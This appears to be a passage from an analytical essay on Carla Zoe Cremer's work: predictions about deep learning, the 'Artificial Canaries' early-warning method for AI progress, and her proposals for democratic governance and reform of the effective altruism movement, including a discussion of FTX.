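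Explanatory models are harder to judge by results. A system that correctly explains a patient's fever may have an internal model of the disease, or it may be recombining explanations that doctors wrote. But the pessimists expected the lack of causal models to hold machines back, and a system that does good scientific work either has such models or doesn't need them. Their prediction therefore looks weaker, even though we still don't know how much these systems understand about causes.

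The question of whether machines must intervene in the world to learn has changed least. Language models learned a great deal without doing so, which suggests that a lot of useful intelligence doesn't require it. Coding agents do intervene in a sense, because they run a program, see what breaks and try again. But software gives quick, cheap feedback and experiments on mice don't, so success at coding is weak evidence that machines can learn the same way in a laboratory or a kitchen.

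All five questions reflected a wider argument about whether deep learning needed only more scale or also new insights. Today's systems owe a lot to larger models and more computing power, but also to new training methods and outside tools, such as programs that check proofs. A pessimist can call these methods and tools the missing insights, while an optimist can call them ordinary progress. One of Cremer's optimists had expected "some ingenuity and good ideas" along the way. Cremer had warned that the meaning of "deep learning" would change.

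She had also suggested a good way to avoid this stalemate. Pessimists would choose tasks that would make them more optimistic if a machine could do the work, and optimists would try to solve those tasks with deep learning. If the two sides had agreed on such tasks in 2021, we could now say more precisely who was right. The questions stayed in use, and *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) repeated all five.

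### How to choose a canary

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed watching for early milestones in AI, which they called "canaries" after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. Even with a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive, a government still needs to know what to watch for in the meantime. A technology's effects are hard to foresee before people use it, and afterwards it may be too late to prevent the harm. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Publications* page lists the work as the best paper at EPAI 2020, a workshop on measuring progress in AI.

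The method starts with an event that people want to be warned of, such as the automation of a large share of jobs. The organisers then pick experts from several disciplines and ask them only about what they know. A machine learning researcher can describe where everyday methods fail without having to guess the path to human-level AI. A psychologist can name human abilities that machines lack. The organisers turn each limitation into a milestone, so "networks cannot reason about causes" becomes "a network can reason about causes". They can then survey a larger group to check whether other experts accept the list.

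Next, the experts draw a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B. They can draw separate graphs and merge them in a moderated discussion, or draw one together and vote where they disagree. Finally, they look for the canaries, which are either milestones with many outgoing arrows or bottlenecks on the only path to something important.

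Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on high-level machine intelligence, using the limitations from Cremer's interviews. One canary they found was flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and retrieve it for use in new environments and tasks. A single arrow leads to it from compact representations, because a system cannot store everything it perceives in full detail. Five arrows lead out of it, to these abilities:

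- reinterpreting old data in the light of new information, which means retrieving and changing what the system has stored
- learning from data that keep changing
- learning continuously as new data arrive
- coping with environments where rewards come long after the actions that earned them, so that the system has to remember what it did
- reasoning by analogy, which means comparing something new with earlier observations

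If all these arrows are right, a breakthrough in memory should be a warning sign of rapid progress in several areas. Their other two candidates were abstract representations that a system can take apart and recombine, and the ability to use concepts for things it cannot see, such as intentions. In a separate example about election manipulation, they suggested that better detection of feelings in text, known as sentiment analysis, could be a warning sign of more persuasive bots.

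Cremer and Whittlestone drew the memory map without a panel of experts, and they call it "far from definitive". Later AI casts doubt on some of its arrows. The language models of 2023 to 2025 became better at analogies and long tasks, although their weights, the numbers that store what a network has learned, normally stayed fixed after training. They therefore did not learn continuously, but they could use the text in their input. Whether the canary worked depends on whether that text counts as a flexible memory. A warning sign needs a test that people agree on beforehand to be useful, and this one had only a short description.

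Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge two further difficulties. A map of which advances unlock others is also useful to anyone who wants to build powerful AI quickly, and a canary helps only if enough time passes between the warning and the event. They still think the attempt is worthwhile, because the alternative is for individual scholars to guess. They would rather have some false alarms than miss a dangerous change, so they suggest setting a low bar for what counts as a canary.

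### Warning signs at AI companies

When Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) republished the paper in the anthology that also contains "Democratising Risk", they still left applying the method to future work. AI companies have meanwhile adopted warning signs of a different kind. In 2025 Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, tied stronger safeguards to capability thresholds. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That May, the company released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached this threshold. The safeguards were meant to make the model's weights harder to steal and to stop people from using the model to develop such weapons.

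Anthropic did not wait for proof, which fits Cremer and Whittlestone's preference for false alarms. Its threshold also came with specific measures that the company had to take, which their canaries lack. But the threshold was for the dangerous ability itself, not for a milestone several steps earlier, and the alarm came when the model was ready for release. Anthropic also wrote the policy and decided how to apply it. Cremer and Whittlestone wanted warning signs to give citizens time to debate a technology while they could still influence it, and an alarm about a finished model leaves very little time for that.

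## Who should decide: democratic risk policy and the reform of effective altruism

Cremer and Kemp want the public to help decide which catastrophic risks society should run and what it should give up to avoid them. People reasonably disagree about which risks are worth taking, so they think it is unfair for a few researchers and donors to settle the question alone. Cremer also thinks wider participation leads to better decisions. In her Vox article *How effective altruists ignored risk*, she wrote that letting more people make important decisions would on average reduce risk, and that hundreds of successful experiments supported this view.

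### Why a mixed group might beat the experts

The best-known theoretical support for this idea is a theorem that the social scientists Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. They proved that, under certain conditions, a random group of problem-solvers does better than a group of the best individuals. Suppose a hospital wants to shorten its waiting times. The best consultant's plan scores 90 out of 100, and she can't see how to improve it. Nine more consultants who think exactly as she does will get stuck at 90 too. A weaker consultant, whose own plans usually score 60, might know the one change that would raise the best consultant's plan to 95.

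The theorem needs these conditions:

- Everyone scores solutions in the same way and accepts a change only if it raises the score.
- The problem is so hard that nobody finds the best solution from every starting point.
- Wherever the search gets stuck short of the best solution, somebody in the pool can improve on it.
- One type of solver is better on average than all the others, and the pool is large enough to fill the top group with copies of that type.
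- The random group is large enough to include the people it needs.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which solvers searched a ring of 2,000 positions with random values between 0 and 100. Ten random solvers working together reached about 94.5 on average, and the ten best reached about 92.6.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore, whose work Cremer and Kemp have recommended to podcast listeners, extended the argument to democracy in her book *Democratic Reason* (2012). A society rarely knows in advance whose knowledge a problem will require, so she thinks it should include everybody, or a random sample if everybody is too many to hold a discussion. For voting she relies partly on another of Page's results:

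(error of the average)² = average of (individual errors)² − average of (distances from the average)²

Diversity helps when people err in different directions. Suppose two engineers predict that a flood will damage 10 and 30 houses, and it damages 22. Their squared errors are 144 and 64, which average 104. Each prediction is 10 away from their average of 20, a squared distance of 100. Subtracting 100 from 104 leaves 4, the squared error of the average prediction, which is off by only two houses. If they had predicted 30 and 50, they would have disagreed just as much, but both would have been too high and their average would have been off by 18.

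In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the Hong-Page theorem is close to trivial, because if somebody can always improve on a bad solution, a group that contains everybody will obviously beat a group of clones. She also found a counterexample to the theorem as published, although an extra assumption repairs the theorem. A trivial theorem can still describe something real, but it can't show that parliaments or citizens' assemblies work this way. In 2019 the philosophers Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and colleagues reran the simulation with less random landscapes, where skill at one problem carried over to the next, and found that a group of the best individuals often did better than a diverse one.

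Existential risk fits the first condition especially poorly. Nobody can try two policies against extinction and see which scores higher, and people may not agree on what to score. Cremer and Kemp stress this disagreement when they criticise techno-utopian values. The more seriously we take the disagreement, the less the theorem supports their case and the more they need the argument from fairness.

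That argument is also incomplete, because people who are not yet born cannot vote. If they have the most to lose from extinction, a longtermist foundation might look after them better than voters who want lower taxes, but they did not choose the foundation either. In 2015, organisers in the Japanese town of Yahaba tried a partial remedy, asking some residents to deliberate as if they were living in 2060. Those residents gave more weight to long-term projects than the others did, though they were still guessing what their descendants would want.

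Participation also takes time. A citizens' assembly usually meets over several weekends, long enough for a new virus to cross the world. Citizens can agree beforehand on rules for officials to apply quickly, which would also limit the emergency powers that worry Cremer and Kemp. Cremer wants experiments to find out where decentralised decisions need central control, and she points to the permanent citizens' assembly on climate in Brussels and to Taiwan's online debates. On Polis, a platform she mentions, people vote on short statements, and the software looks for those that otherwise opposed groups both support. Projects like these show that large groups can deliberate and find common ground. It is harder to show that they decide correctly, because researchers can seldom check whether an answer to a political question is right.

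### The 2020 essay on value-alignment

Cremer had applied similar reasoning to effective altruism in her July 2020 essay. People who agree work together quickly, so a movement that wants the most good per dollar has a reason to hire and fund people who already share its views. She thought three features of the movement strengthened this preference over time. Its members were alike, mostly young, white, male and highly educated. A few central organisations handed out money, jobs and advice, and staff moved between them. Members prized intelligence so much that they deferred to a handful of admired thinkers.

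Together these features weaken criticism, though nobody intends it. A member who is puzzled by a leader's decision may disagree with it or may not have understood it, and speaking up risks looking slow. Leaders therefore hear many small objections but few fundamental ones. They keep choosing people who think as they do, and like the ten identical consultants, they all get stuck in the same place.

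Cremer cited survey figures showing that, in 2019, 81 per cent of respondents in the movement leaned towards consequentialism, 7 per cent towards virtue ethics and 3 per cent towards deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules. Among philosophers the shares were 23, 18 and 25 per cent. Cremer acknowledged that consequentialism might be correct. A more likely explanation for the difference is that a movement about doing the most good attracts people who judge acts by their results. Members who agree on ethics may still disagree on facts, such as how dangerous AI is.

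Cremer admitted that the evidence on cognitive diversity was sparse and that her own experience could not make up for the lack. She did not want maximum diversity, since a group that agrees on nothing gets little done. She asked the movement to define value-alignment, measure it and work out how much of it was useful. One reader shared her worry about hero worship but thought that some of her examples, admiring questions to MacAskill in an online discussion, were ordinary politeness.

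In the Vox article, Cremer wrote that somebody leaked a document to her in 2019, when it was circulating at the Centre for Effective Altruism. By her account, it proposed to score people who attended the movement's conferences by their "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value", or PELTIV, and to share the results with 80,000 Hours. The criteria included integrity, conscientiousness, IQ and being "value-aligned". Candidates earned points for IQ only if it was above 120, and lost points if it was 100. People who worked on global poverty or climate change scored low, while those who worked on AI or for the movement's own organisations scored highest. Thirteen points were worth three million "aligned dollars". The test cases were real people, some of whom Cremer knew.

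She acknowledged that it was clearly a draft. The person behind it told her that the Centre had dropped the measure and agreed that the community should hear about it, but according to Cremer, the community never did.

Griffes (2023), in *[Link] How effective altruists ignored risk*, shared her article on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter asked the Centre what information it collected about members and how it justified the scores. The archived discussion contains no answer from the Centre. Another commenter compared the document to the contact databases that most charities keep, in which Greenpeace, for example, might flag a student as a likely future donor. This comparison explains why the Centre would want a database, but not why it would guess people's IQs or lower their scores for working on poverty. Still, the story rests on one witness and a draft that the Centre may never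 have used.

### The reforms Cremer proposed

After the dispute over "Democratising Risk", funders said they wanted to pay for criticism of the movement. Cremer replied with *EA Structural Reforms*, a draft that she circulated among them and wrote with input from Kemp. List A contained ideas she was "pretty sure about", and she wanted the movement to hire somebody full time to work out how to carry them out. These were its main items:

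- legal, financial and social support for whistleblowers in the movement's organisations
- a list of funders on every institution's website, and detailed reports on conflicts of interest in grant-making
- a 50 per cent cut, within five years, in each institution's reliance on the movement's own funders
- collective decisions about grants, also within five years
- conference debates between leaders, lesser-known members and outside critics, in place of friendly interviews with leaders
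- a yearly online vote on members' worries about the central organisations, which would promise beforehand to address the top few

*Bad Omens in current EA Governance* describes the kind of conflict of interest such reports would cover. Giving What We Can recommended donations to funds run by Effective Ventures, the charity it belonged to. One of these funds had paid $177,000 to another of the charity's projects in July 2021.

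The plan for collective grants was more cautious than its critics sometimes implied. Organisers would start with small sums in a "safe" cause area and compare several ways of deciding. At the same time, a random sample of effective altruists would review an existing committee's decisions. Participants would discuss the arguments in public and then vote, with experts' votes counting for more where appropriate. One option was quadratic voting, in which one vote on a proposal takes one credit, two take four and three take nine. Somebody with 100 credits could cast ten votes for a single grant or five for each of four grants. This lets people show how strongly they feel, but each extra vote on the same proposal takes more credits than the last.

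List B contained ideas she thought needed more research. Journalists would get full access to the movement's institutions, more outsiders would work there, and directors would no longer decide alone on strategy, hiring and funding. She also proposed a "counter foundation" to investigate the movement and other philanthropists, with a guaranteed minimum budget tied to what the movement spent elsewhere.

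The draft gives almost no reasons for individual measures. Cremer wrote that she would type out her reasons only if she got a clear signal that it was worth her time. Her reluctance is understandable after the reception of her paper, but it left readers to guess why the target was 50 per cent or why five years was enough.

In February 2022 Cremer spent an hour in MacAskill's office arguing for measures like these. She followed up with an email to him and his team at the Forethought Foundation, a research organisation, listing the steps needed to test decentralised grant-making. By her account, MacAskill told her that opinion among the leadership was quite diverse, and nobody adopted any of her suggestions. The movement ran an essay competition for its critics that year, which resembles the "red team" on list B. But MacAskill had offered to fund red teams before he met her, so the competition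 is weak evidence of her influence.

### Would the reforms have helped with FTX?

After FTX collapsed in November 2022, Cremer blamed effective altruists for taking large risks on behalf of others while rejecting institutions built to catch mistakes. She did not blame longtermism or utilitarianism, although many people did. She argued that with such institutions, effective altruists could have been wrong about Bankman-Fried and come to little harm. She also noted that ordinary safeguards can fail. Enron, for example, had thorough reporting on conflicts of interest before its fraud came to light.

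Cremer wrote that rewards for whistleblowers and democratic grant-making would probably have reduced the movement's exposure to Bankman-Fried, and that more openness would have shown more people the warning signs. She did not claim that her reforms would have stopped his fraud, which took place inside a private company they did not cover. In the discussion of her article, Jan Kulveit objected that Sequoia, SoftBank and Temasek had billions at stake and missed the fraud too. Griffes answered that investors were rushing to close deals, while prominent effective altruists had mentored Bankman-Fried for years and knew his staff far better than the investors did.

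MacAskill's recollections support Kulveit on the fraud itself. In a 2024 podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?*, he said he had stayed in touch with people who quit Alameda after an early dispute with Bankman-Fried. One of them kept most of his life savings on FTX. In September 2022 MacAskill asked Nishad Singh, the exchange's head of engineering, whether anything was wrong with the company. Singh said no, and later pleaded guilty to fraud. Requiring a conflict-of-interest report would probably not have revealed any more.

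The reforms could most plausibly have limited the damage by spreading warnings about Bankman-Fried's character. The people who left Alameda had called him reckless, and in March 2023 Time magazine reported that leaders of the movement had received repeated warnings about him. A whistleblower scheme might have brought these complaints to more people. The complaints would not have revealed the missing deposits, but they could have made MacAskill slower to advise Bankman-Fried's Future Fund or to hold him up as a model donor.

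Democratic grant-making would have done much less, because it doesn't change where the money comes from. The Future Fund gave many outside "regrantors" money to distribute, but all of that money still came from Bankman-Fried. A commenter on a later forum post thought the fund had trusted more regrantors, and sooner, than Open Philanthropy had.

A wider range of donors would have helped more. Effective Ventures, the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, later agreed to repay about $27 million to the FTX estate, the amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. But Cremer's target was five years away, and FTX collapsed nine months after her meeting with MacAskill. Bankman-Fried had also seemed to solve the movement's dependence on Moskovitz. In *EA and the current funding situation*, written before the collapse, MacAskill put Bankman-Fried's fortune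 at $24 billion, compared with the $14 billion available to Open Philanthropy two years earlier. Cremer's rule would have avoided this problem because it required money from outside the movement, not just from a second donor within it.

None of this would have done much for FTX's customers. By MacAskill's estimate, more than a million people could not get their money out.

### Who would get a vote?

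In January 2023 an anonymous group of effective altruists published "Doing EA Better", a very long critique of the movement. The group repeated Cremer's demand for collective funding decisions within five years almost word for word. It went further by asking donors to hand much of their wealth to bodies the movement controlled and calling for the big funders to split into smaller ones within three years.

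*The EA community does not own its donors' money* appeared on the forum soon afterwards and traced the idea to Cremer. According to this reply, Open Philanthropy's money belongs to Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and a donor's interest in a community does not oblige them to obey it. Organisations that refused their money in protest would risk their employees' livelihoods and scare off new donors. The foundation's leaders had spent years studying these questions and, according to the reply, were better at choosing grants than almost anybody else in the movement, let alone a group picked by lottery. The reply was more open to giving members a say in EA Funds, which belonged to the community in a way that a private foundation does not.

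Moskovitz answered that he had seriously considered Cremer's proposal. He had consulted Justin Rosenstein, his co-founder at the software company Asana, who now favoured choosing decision-makers by lottery. Neither could find a good way to define who counted as an effective altruist. Anyone could join in order to vote, and organised groups would do so because large sums were at stake. Rosenstein thought an electorate worked only if it consisted of the people living in a particular place or of the whole world.

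This is a serious problem for the five-year goal but a much smaller one for the experiments that were supposed to come first. Few people would infiltrate a movement to control a small fund, and a randomly selected panel that only reviews grants controls no money. When somebody pressed Moskovitz on small trials, he asked why they needed his approval, since other donors could pay for them. He also suggested an appeals board for conflicts of interest and complaints of retaliation, which would have addressed some of Cremer's concerns without a vote.

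Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy objected more fundamentally that the usual moral reasons for democracy support giving power to everybody affected, whereas effective altruists are a self-selected few. Another commenter gave the example that people in Kenya have a better claim than effective altruists to decide where bed nets go. *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?* likewise connects the proposed reforms to "participatory funding", in which the people a charity affects control its decisions. Cremer's plan let outsiders take part in some decisions, but its basic electorate was the movement itself. If the movement's members are as alike as she says, letting more of them vote would add less diversity than her argument needs.

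### What has changed since

By June 2023 MacAskill also favoured decentralisation. He wrote that the movement had the disadvantages of both centralisation and decentralisation, because outsiders saw a single organisation while nobody was in charge of it. He wanted more large donors, a new regranting programme and independence for some projects inside Effective Ventures. He also planned to leave that charity's board.

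In the Clearer Thinking interview, he named governance as one of his main lessons from FTX. Reading about white-collar crime had led him to think that oversight and good incentives prevent more fraud than trying to spot bad people. He also warned against assuming that effective altruists are more honest than other people. Cremer had written something very similar fifteen months earlier, though he credited research on fraud for the change in his thinking.

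MacAskill and Cremer still meant different things by decentralisation. He wanted more independent organisations, while she wanted more people to share in each organisation's decisions. A movement could have a hundred independent charities, each run by a director who answers to the same donor, and meet his aim but not hers.

Most of the reforms that followed were of his kind. Effective Ventures began to break up into separate organisations, and several of them got new leaders. A reform project led by Julia Wise of the Centre for Effective Altruism produced advice on boards, conflicts of interest and whistleblowing in 2023, but could not enforce it. In 2025 the trend partly reversed when EA Funds merged back into the Centre.

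In the forum's "donation election", first held in 2023, users vote on how to divide a fund of tens of thousands of dollars. This is the closest thing to Cremer's collective grants, and it resembles the small trials on list A. But there is no public sign that a major funder has let a vote make its decisions, or that the movement has set up a whistleblower scheme covering all its organisations.

Cremer's deadline for halving reliance on the movement's own funders falls in early 2027. MacAskill estimated in 2023 that Open Philanthropy supplied about 70 per cent of the money for building the movement. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made roughly $840 million in grants across all its causes in 2025, and Jacobin still described it as the movement's dominant grant-maker in November 2026.
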